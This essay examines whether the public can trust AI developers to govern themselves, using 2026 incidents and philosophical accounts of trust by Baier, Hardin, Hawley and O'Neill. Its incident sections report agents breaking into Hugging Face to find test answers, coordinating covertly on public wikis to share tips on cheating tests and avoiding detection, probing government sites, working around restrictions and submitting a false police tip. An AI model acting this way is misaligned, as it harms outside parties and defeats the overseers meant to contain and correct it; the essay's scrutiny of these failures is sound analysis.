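# Public trust in AI developers' self-governance after a safety failure

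## How AI developers govern themselves, and the safety failures of 2026

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models, write most of their own safety rules, apply them to their own work and decide what happens when someone breaks them. This is called self-governance, or self-regulation. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), admitted that their models had acted on other people's computers in ways nobody had asked for. No physical harm was reported and the known damage was small, but these were still safety failures, events in which a developer's safeguards did not prevent harm, or a serious risk of it, to outsiders. Voters, customers and legislators then had to judge whether developers should keep regulating themselves.

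### What self-governance consists of

Self-governance at a large developer usually consists of a published safety framework, an internal safety committee, internal testing and some voluntary promises. OpenAI has all of these. In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the company defines the most serious risks from its models and explains how it means to manage them.

OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in describes a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders, who judge what the models can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, then make recommendations to management. Above them is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI calls this committee's oversight independent. The committee may be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the organisation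 it checks. Independent oversight in the fuller sense requires a body that the developer does not control and cannot dismiss, and that has access to what it needs to see.

Testing gives the committees evidence for their decisions. Before release, staff give a model tasks to find out what harm it could do. They often switch off its usual safeguards first, because a model's refusal to attack a computer reveals little about whether it could. Developers may also promise to let outsiders examine a model or to publish reports of incidents, but they can withdraw these promises unless a law prevents it.

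Rules can also come from outside the developer, for example from an industry body. Rival companies agree on common standards and pay an organisation to inspect them, as American nuclear operators did after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A company that falls short then has to answer to its competitors, who suffer if it discredits the whole industry. AI developers had no such common rule for reporting incidents in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI itself argued in September that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing cases in which models behave in unintended ways.

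Companies and governments can also share the work of making and enforcing rules. The closest example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which outside experts drafted with developers taking part. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The United States moved somewhat in this direction in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced systems. The vetting covers national security risks and can last up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

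Laws bind developers whether or not they consent. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report certain critical incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act imposes its own reporting duties. Public authorities can penalise developers that ignore these requirements.

In practice these layers merge, sometimes in a single document. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety practices correspond to the Californian act and the European code. The company's own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In the new document, OpenAI undertakes to draw on tests, outside research, internal and external experts, monitoring after release and the investigation of any serious incident. The developer therefore still writes most of the framework that the state asks for, and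 whether that framework binds the developer is a separate question.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task through many steps on its own. OpenAI was running an internal test of the agents' hacking ability in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet, and the agents went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

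The intrusion lasted three days, but the record OpenAI later published goes back to the spring. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service not intended for that purpose. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both the messaging and the internet access around the same time. OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May.

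On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the internal service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. This decision probably matters more than any other in the chronology for judging OpenAI's self-governance. The monitoring had worked, and people had looked at roughly the right evidence two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test run. Perhaps strange behaviour looked normal in an exercise meant to provoke attacks. That would make the decision easier to understand, but it would also mean that the test made the danger it was supposed to measure harder to notice.

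The activity continued for another week, until the internal service failed late on 4 July. Another alert came the next day, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, made changes over two days, and told the supplier about the flaw they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since admitted that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not, at that point, know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though responders had described it on 27 June.

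Agents had internet access again on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Two days after that inquiry, on 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to begin shutting down the tests. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same event. In its public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the 19 July alert, but by then the intrusion had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly.

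The damage known at the time was limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI later conceded in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

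OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review that followed, and the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike along with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. In their joint report, the nonprofits wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart (METR, 2026). They had noticed gaps in the records they received, and in mid-August OpenAI gave them a fuller set. They thanked the company and wrote that the extra data had greatly strengthened their report. The nonprofits were independent enough to publish under their own names, but what they could see depended on what OpenAI chose to share. State governments have other ways to seek evidence. Fifteen states demanded that evidence be kept, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to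 The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### The German wiki

While OpenAI was facing questions about the Hugging Face incident, some of its officials already knew about an earlier one. OpenAI agents had been writing on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers that anyone could edit. They began on 11 May, according to dates that the software developer Simon Willison took from the researchers who uncovered the activity. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating in their tests and avoiding detection. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

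The first person outside OpenAI to notice may well have been the site's moderator, who began deleting pages in June. The agents then created backup pages. In late August, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open internet for unauthorised agents and found the wiki. The public heard nothing until the group published its findings on 4 September. The same day, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and agreed that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

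OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet are in dispute. Four people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity but had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation, and said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The claims of resistance rest on unnamed sources, but OpenAI itself conceded that it had not made the episode public.

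The company's silence broke no American disclosure law, because none covered the case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". Two Democratic congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the July break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer.

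Europe did have a reporting duty. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days for serious incidents and two for the worst, and The Next Web adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But these reports go to officials, not the public, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the European categories. OpenAI's complaint about a missing standard had some merit, though the company had benefited from the gap.

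The wiki was one of several sites. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had matched the German posts to traces on other sites, including a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for high school chemistry. One investigator counted 18 further sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The reporters could not verify each claim, but everyone they spoke to put the total above ten. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers elsewhere were finding more traces, most of them small and many unconfirmed, and had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Helmut Leitner, the retired developer who hosts DseWiki, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

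The posts were about obscure research questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued to Seetharaman and Satter that this weakens one reassuring explanation of the July break-in, that models attack things only when someone is testing whether they can. He also regarded the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki itself as attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

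### Government websites and a false police tip

OpenAI had promised a framework for reporting misalignment, the failure of AI systems to follow human intentions. By 17 September it had released its first reports under that framework, covering six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 25 September it announced that it was reviewing several further cases from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions.

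At the Department of Education, agents had found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, they took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI warned both agencies. The commission replied that nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the department found no sign that its website or databases were affected, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a more serious incident in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company paused training of its latest models within hours of its own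 announcement.

Two weeks later, on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and the company's own daily use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

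The case that drew the most attention began in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems not to have misled any detectives. But the police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

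The time it took for news of these episodes to come out varied a great deal.

| Episode | Who noticed first | Who told the public | Time from the event to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI later named its own models | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for its cause |
| German wiki, from 11 May | Probably the site's moderator, in June | Outside researchers and Reuters | Almost 17 weeks |
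| US government websites, summer | Unclear | OpenAI | Up to about three months |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | Anthropic, after about two months | Anthropic | 10 to 14 weeks |

An event's severity may partly explain how quickly the public heard about it, but the victim seems to matter too. Hugging Face had a security team and good reason to warn its users, so the public heard within days. At a hobbyist wiki, someone was deleting pages by hand. When the people affected could not investigate, the timing of disclosure depended on the developer or on strangers who happened to look.

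### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Newspapers mostly described the agents as rogue, and several experts objected. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word when he spoke to Stokel-Walker about the July break-in. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and its solution was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in a narrower sense. He argued that the model had not formed malicious goals, but that its actions were far from what OpenAI had intended, and that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish a test. Neither thinks that the machine rebelled. Hobbhahn's version fits the record better, because OpenAI had tried to keep these agents off the internet, and Woodward's account leaves that out.

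Saying that a machine has "gone rogue" affects who gets the blame, because it can make the machine's maker look almost like another victim. Woodward thought that letting the agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways", and Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test appeared to have been neither well contained nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, was more forgiving of the test itself. He said companies had run such tests for years, but the models had become more powerful. He too thought that better planning could have limited the breach.

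Others suspected that the dramatic language served OpenAI's interests. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take claims that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. That may explain the July statement, in which OpenAI emphasized how capable its models had become, but it fits less well with the wiki, which the company did not mention publicly until others had found it. Leitner, whose server had carried thousands of the agents' messages, did not blame the AI, which in his view had only done what people built it to do. He told Satter and Seetharaman that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it".

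## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a kind of reliance. To rely on someone is to act on the expectation that they will do something, whatever their reason. To trust someone is to rely on them and also expect them to honour a commitment, so a failure feels like a betrayal and not only a disappointment. A trustworthy party is competent and willing to do what people trust them to do. People can misjudge trustworthiness, so a poll that finds low trust in AI developers is weak evidence that the developers are untrustworthy.

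Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. A developer might report a break-in because it cares about the victims, wants to keep its customers or fears legal action, and outsiders would see the same report in each case. Whether they could trust the developer or only rely on it depends on which account of trust is right.

### What trust adds to reliance

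In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. She gave the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there because they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also believe that he wants them to come to no harm. Immanuel Kant's neighbours likewise relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so he would have disappointed them if he had slept in one morning, but not let them down.

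The shop also shows how trust differs from mere acceptance. Customers may put up with an arrangement while feeling suspicious and anxious about it, and someone who kept using ChatGPT after the Hugging Face break-in may simply have had work to finish. Baier's definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability" can blur this difference. She meant that the other person could act from ill will or indifference, but the truster does not expect it. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she explained that she had not meant a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage. Trust usually grows without anyone deciding on it, and people tend to notice it only once someone has damaged it.

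Confidence is a prediction that things will turn out well, and it can rest on anything that makes the prediction likely. In *Trusting groups*, the philosopher Matthew Bennett (2023) points out that Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his routine, could have kept doing so even after learning that it was a pathological compulsion. Similarly, someone might be confident that a developer will admit to a break-in because the victim is about to announce it anyway, whether or not the developer is honest. People can also trust someone without much confidence in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that being relied on will make the teenager more responsible.

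### Goodwill, interest and commitment

Baier argued that reliance becomes trust when it includes an expectation of goodwill. She analysed trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something the first person values. The person who receives it needs some discretion in looking after it, since nobody can write instructions for every case. That discretion has limits, and a babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has overstepped them, even if she meant well. Discretion also creates a danger that someone will misuse it, pass off the result as an honest mistake, keep the other person's trust and do more harm. This danger is acute in self-governance, because the developer that decides whether to stop a risky test usually also writes the first account of what went wrong.

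Critics doubt that trust is reliance on another's goodwill. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her, and people often trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. The philosopher Karen Jones once favoured broadening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, but came to think that this makes the word meaningless. The difficulty seems greater for a company, whose goodwill would have to extend to millions of people it knows nothing about.

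The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust by self-interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he wrote that my trust in you rests on a belief that you stand to gain by taking my concerns seriously, because "You value the continuation of our relationship". Hardin called this encapsulated interest, since my interests become part of yours. It requires you to attend to my interests because you want to keep dealing with me, not just because they happen to coincide with yours.

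Hardin's account fits commercial life well, but it works less well for interests that the other party can safely ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around for his sexual daydreams. He wants the relationship to continue and looks after most of their interests, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The account also offers little to people who have no relationship with the company, such as the man who hosts the German wiki, who was only a bystander to OpenAI's tests.

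The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The commitment may be explicit or implied, and it may come with a job. A trustworthy person acts in line with their commitments, "regardless of motive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the account with an office worker who always brings too much lunch. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but the worker never promised to share them and so would not betray the colleague by eating everything.

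Hawley's account is especially useful on distrust, which philosophers had mostly neglected. On this account, we distrust someone when we believe they have a commitment and decline to rely on them to meet it. Someone who does not ask a busy colleague for help need not distrust her. Likewise, people who have never thought about AI developers, or who do not believe that developers owe them anything, neither trust nor distrust them. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies a similar idea to politics: citizens should ask which commitments an official has and whether the official is fulfilling them, more than whether the official is motivated to serve citizens' interests.

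The account has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. So people sometimes trust others to do more than they have committed to, or even the opposite. A developer could likewise keep every commitment in a thin safety framework and still leave people feeling betrayed.

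### Whether people can trust a company

Baier included firms and nations among the parties that people trust, but she later wrote that her account could not easily cover organisations. Hawley went further in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), arguing that people may lose very little by asking only whether groups are reliable, rather than whether they are trustworthy.

Hawley argued that people angry at a company can direct their resentment at individuals, even ones they cannot name, just as someone who finds graffiti on the front door can resent whoever wrote it. Their anger therefore need not show that they trust the company itself, even if only a trusted party can betray. She compared a company's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. In her view, the spokesperson does not vouch for the statement's truth, but the people who design, run and maintain the machine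 may still be to blame if it gives false readings.

Hawley also argued that the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability matters less for institutions. Individuals have no general duty to be reliable in whatever way would suit other people, so the word "trustworthy" refers to the things they do owe. But citizens can require public institutions to be reliable in the ways that matter. Her claim was about public institutions, and AI developers are private companies. People who argue about self-governance disagree about how much the public may require of these companies, so this part of her argument cannot settle the question.

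Bennett replies that organisations can meet the requirements of trust without having feelings. He grants that it may be a mistake to resent a company as one resents a person. BP, for example, could not feel the pain of what it had done when its negligence killed 11 workers in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But trust, on his account, requires only that the other party can take on commitments, understand and carry them out, and respond to reasons that others offer. Companies sign contracts and accept legal duties when they open a factory. Trade union members rely on their union to work out a strategy and also argue with it about that strategy.

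Trust in an organisation is not always just trust in its staff. People can keep trusting an institution after all its personnel have changed, and they can doubt one whose employees are all admirable because they expect its bureaucracy to frustrate the employees' efforts. At OpenAI, for example, responders had described the agents' message board, but the information did not reach the leaders in charge of incidents. Part of the fault lies in how information moved through the company, which an inquiry into individual employees' character would not reveal.

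Bennett also separates three ways of learning whether a factory is polluting a river. Residents can test the waste water themselves, study the evidence that the company files with a regulator, or take the company at its word. They depend on its trustworthiness in the full sense only when they take its word. The investigators who searched old wikis for agents' posts did the equivalent of testing the water. METR and Redwood Research studied evidence that OpenAI supplied, and had to notice its gaps themselves. People who believed OpenAI's statement of 21 July took the company at its word.

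On balance, Bennett's argument is stronger where a company has made definite public promises, because those promises belong to the company and outlast the managers who drafted them. Hawley wanted only to shift the burden of proof and did not claim to have shown that groups can never be trustworthy. Her advice to look for the responsible individuals remains sound, because a company can break a promise without anyone inside it feeling that they have broken their own.

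### Two developers and the threat of lawsuits

Suppose two developers publish the same safety framework. Each stops a test when a serious alert comes in, warns anyone whose systems its models have entered, and tells the public within a week. The first does this because it means to keep a commitment it made to the public, and the second because it fears lawsuits. If a new law then shields developers from liability, the first carries on as before, but the second stops issuing warnings.

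On Baier's account, a public that knew these motives could rely on both developers while the threat lasted, but could trust only the committed one, and only if its commitment expressed some concern for the people at risk and not just pride in following rules. When the fearful developer stopped, an informed public would feel exposed but not betrayed, as shop customers might when the guards go home. If the developer had claimed to care and people had believed it, they would have trusted it mistakenly and could rightly feel betrayed.

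Hardin's account focuses on what each developer needs from the public. A company that fears lawsuits does not necessarily value its relationship with the people who might sue, since the law merely makes it expensive to harm them. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of Hardin's kind amounts to no more than knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this oversimplifies, and the fearful developer helps to show why. The public has power over that developer through the courts without trusting it, and loses that power when the law changes. If the developer had also depended on subscribers who would leave if it stopped warning people, it might well have kept warning them, and Hardin could then have called it trustworthy towards those subscribers. His account is harder to apply to the committed developer. If that developer would keep its promise even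 if it lost every customer, encapsulated interest does not explain its conduct. But Hardin described encapsulated interest as only one of the important reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, so he could accept a different reason in this case.

The most surprising result comes from Hawley's 2014 account, on which both developers are trustworthy in this respect until the law changes. Both have made the same commitments and both keep them, so people who rely on them to keep their word trust them both. Once the law removes the threat of lawsuits, the fearful developer becomes untrustworthy, because its promises still hold and it breaks them. Anyone who saw the new law coming could already have distrusted that developer. But if it had only complied with the law and published no framework, it might have had no commitment to break, and the public would have had reason to stop relying on it but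 not to distrust it. Publishing a framework therefore matters even when nobody can enforce it, because it gives people grounds to accuse the developer of betrayal.

On Margaret Urban Walker's theory, a company could become untrustworthy overnight without any change in its character, which may seem strange. This is possible because she thinks a trustworthy person may act from fear of penalties. Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, also defends an account of trustworthiness that requires no particular motive. Hawley seems to have had some sympathy for the opposing view that motive matters. In 2017 she wrote that someone who reliably obeys a benevolent despot under duress "is not displaying her trustworthiness". Bennett amends her account so that the commitment itself must motivate the action, which means that only a developer motivated by its commitment is a proper object of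 trust. For similar reasons, he prefers a political party that carries out its manifesto out of belief to one that does so for fear of a public backlash.

On any of these accounts, even Hawley's view that companies are only ever reliable or unreliable, the public should want to know why a developer behaves well, because the reason is evidence of how it will behave when circumstances change. The developers' records were identical until the law changed. The German wiki episode is close to a real example. OpenAI sent a report to the European Commission, which administers a reporting duty, but did not volunteer the episode to the American public, to whom it owed no such report. This resembles the fearful developer's conduct, but it is far from proof that fear was the motive, because the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI may have thought the episode too minor to announce.

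### Trustworthiness before trust

More trust is not always better, because trust can easily be misplaced. In *How to trust intelligently*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) wrote that "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust." Sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British parliament, her example of too much trust was the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. O'Neill wrote that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. One might therefore reasonably trust a developer to find flaws in software but not to report its own failures.

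O'Neill is also sceptical about the evidence that trust has collapsed. She told Times Higher Education that reported mistrust has more to do with what people tell pollsters than with any active refusal to trust. Someone may tell a pollster that they distrust technology companies and then share their medical history with a chatbot. In the same interview she complained that institutions had spent 40 years building systems of accountability, often unintelligently, so her argument does not simply support more regulation. Bennett also credits her with the argument that demands for transparency can give people an incentive to be dishonest. For example, a developer that must publish a count of its incidents has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

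A serious objection to putting trustworthiness first is that institutions need people to actually trust them, and deserving trust is not enough. Paul Faulkner argues in *Finding Trust in Government* that trust is essential to democratic government. A solvent bank can fail if its depositors panic. If an honest developer discovers that its agents have broken into other companies' systems, its warning helps only if those companies believe it quickly enough to act. On this view, public trust is worth pursuing for its own sake, and a developer that ignores it while perfecting its internal procedures has neglected part of its job.

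O'Neill would probably accept the premise that institutions need trust but reject the conclusion. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, she said that guarantees are always incomplete, that there is no complete answer to who will guard the guardians, and that "At some point we just have to trust." But trust is other people's response, and a developer can properly influence it only through its conduct and the evidence it lets them see. A publicity campaign that raised trust without changing either would work just as well for a fraudster like Madoff. *Trust in institutions and governance* (2020), a handbook chapter, takes a compatible view, recommending policies that make institutions more trustworthy and reliably signal this to the public.

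This reply seems right about what developers should aim for, but it does not fully solve the problem. Good evidence takes time to build up, and people may ignore it or judge an honest developer by a rival's failures. O'Neill could fairly call such mistrust misplaced, but the developer would still have to issue its warning to people who did not believe it.

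## When public trust is warranted

Trust is warranted when the trusted party deserves it and those who trust it have good reasons to think so. Philosophers have studied this in most detail in the case of scientists, whom the public trusts mainly as sources of information. AI developers ask for the same kind of trust whenever they publish safety test results, and for more than that when they want the public to let them govern themselves.

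### Basic trust

The most systematic account comes from Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?* ("Epistemic" here means concerned with knowledge.) They consider a member of the public, a scientist or group of scientists, and a claim. The person has what they call warranted basic trust only if all of these conditions hold:

- The scientist believes the claim and communicates it honestly, without suppressing anything crucial.
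- The person treats the scientist's word as a strong reason to believe the claim, though other evidence could outweigh it.
- The claim comes from reliable research, which means that the scientist used methods that make it likely enough to be true.
- The person relies on the scientist because she has good reasons to believe that the research is reliable and the scientist honest.

Honesty and reliable research make the scientist trustworthy, while the other two conditions concern the person who trusts. The public's trust is warranted when the trust of enough of its members is warranted.

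The condition about the scientist's word excludes some cases that look like trust. Irzik and Kurtulmus imagine a dictator who fears poison and drinks the water his aide offers only if the aide drinks from the same source. The dictator believes the water is safe because the aide evidently believes it, but he does not trust the aide. A person is in a similar position if they think a model is safe because the developer's executives let their own children use it. The condition also allows for doubt. A patient who hears conflicting diagnoses from two doctors can suspend judgement and still trust both.

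For trust to be warranted, Irzik and Kurtulmus require the research to be reliable, but not the claim to be true, since reliable research can still produce a false result. Someone who trusts an unsound study because of misleading evidence has misplaced her trust, even if she is not to blame. A person who picks an excellent scientist at random is only lucky, so her trust is not warranted either. They compare these requirements to the traditional definition of knowledge, on which a belief must be both true and justified. A developer could therefore deserve the public's trust while the public had no warrant for giving it.

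### The MMR vaccine

Irzik and Kurtulmus test their account on the British controversy over the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital, and his colleagues published a study of twelve patients in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. It suggested that the vaccine could trigger a bowel disease that caused autism. The vaccine does not cause autism, and a commentary in the same issue explained why the study was weak. Wakefield's specialist clinic was likely to attract children with both bowel problems and autism, and the signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children receive the vaccine.

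Most parents could not have assessed those points, but they could see that Wakefield was a doctor at a major teaching hospital and that a respected journal had published him. Irzik and Kurtulmus think these facts gave the public reason to trust him in 1998. But that trust was not warranted, because the research was unreliable. It later emerged that he had also been dishonest, manipulating the data and hiding his financial interests.

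The controversy peaked in 2002, after a BBC documentary and measles outbreaks. Between February and mid-September, major British news outlets ran 285 stories on the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. About half gave Wakefield's claims and the scientific consensus equal coverage, and 32% contained only information against the vaccine. By then the Medical Research Council, the government agency that funds medical research, had reviewed the evidence repeatedly and found no support for the link. Its first two reports gave lay readers little information about the people who wrote them. The 2001 report, written partly for the public, gave the reviewers' credentials, explained how the council had chosen them and disclosed their possible conflicts of interest.

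Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that parents could have worked out whom to trust in 2002, "with some effort". That seems a little generous to the press, since a parent had to find a report on a government agency's website while newspapers suggested that the experts were evenly split. But the comparison between the council's reports is useful because it shows that the council was right from the start but didn't give people much reason to believe it until 2001. By 2010 *The Lancet* had retracted the study and the General Medical Council had struck Wakefield off the medical register, so people no longer needed much effort to work out whom to trust.

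### How much evidence is enough

People can have basic trust in an expert and still hesitate to act on what the expert tells them. Irzik and Kurtulmus give the example of a lecturer whose two teaching assistants supervise an exam in separate rooms. Each reports a student for cheating. The lecturer knows that both assistants are honest and competent, but she particularly dreads accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares this worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheater. The lecturer will act more readily on the first assistant's report.

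Irzık and Kurtulmus use the term enhanced trust for trust that meets two conditions beyond those of basic trust. When public welfare is at stake, the scientists must weigh the risks of error as the public would, and the public must have good reason to believe that they have. *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science* illustrates the difference with an investor who is deciding whether to put all his money into a new company that a qualified adviser recommends. He should put in some of his money if the adviser enjoys risk, and can put in all of it if the adviser is as cautious as he is. Basic trust is therefore worth having, but people who have only that should take some precautions.

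The philosopher Torsten Wilholt denies that scientists usually have a single most reliable method available. If they did, the enhanced conditions might look odd, because one might expect a good scientist to use that method and leave values out of it. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt (2015) considers a rapid HIV test given to all 80 million people in Germany, about 40,000 of whom carry the virus. The test detects every infection and wrongly flags 0.3% of healthy people. He compares it with a fake test that always comes back negative.

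| | Rapid HIV test | Fake test that is always negative |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 239,880 | 0 |
| Infections missed | 0 | 40,000 |
| Correct results overall | 99.70% | 99.95% |

The fake test, which never detects an infection, is more accurate overall but useless. The real test is better because missing an infection is much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a judgement about consequences. The same arithmetic applies to the tools developers use to monitor their models. If dangerous behaviour is rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm will be right almost all the time.

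Wilholt adds that a method should also produce definite results at a reasonable rate for the effort spent, which he calls its power. Scientists who demand stronger statistical evidence make fewer mistakes but reach far fewer conclusions. He therefore describes a method by three quantities:

⟨reliability of positive results, reliability of negative results, power⟩

For a given amount of effort, improving one of these usually makes another worse. A scientist can't choose the right trade-off just by wanting to find the truth, because all three are part of finding it. The scientist also has to know how bad each mistake would be and how valuable each correct answer would be. *Epistemic Trust in Science* (Wilholt, 2013) concluded that trusting someone as a source of information ideally includes relying on them to have the right attitude toward the consequences of their work.

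Research communities settle these judgements by convention, such as the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, rather than study by study. Scientists follow the conventions whether or not they agree with the values behind them, so colleagues can use their results without guessing at their values. Wilholt thinks that outsiders who disagree with a convention can still rely on the results, though more guardedly, if the convention is predictable. Such reliance is harder with AI developers, because each writes its own safety framework and can revise it.

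Wilholt's argument has critics. *Inductive Risk* separates two assumptions behind arguments of this kind: that science's internal standards can only settle arbitrarily how much evidence is enough, and that social values may legitimately settle it instead. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, arguing that scientists should only report how probable a claim is and let others decide what to do about it. That may work for a climate scientist, but it does not help a self-governing developer, which both estimates the danger and decides whether to go ahead.

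Suppose a developer's staff have to decide whether to stop a test. Let *p* be the probability that the test is dangerous, *H* the harm if they let a dangerous test continue, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. They should stop when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the developer thinks the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless stop, it should stop the test once the probability of danger passes 10%. If the public thinks the harm would be 99 times as bad, it would want the test stopped at 1%. At 5%, honest and competent staff would let the test run, and the public would object if it knew. This developer could satisfy every condition for basic trust and still fail to earn enhanced trust.

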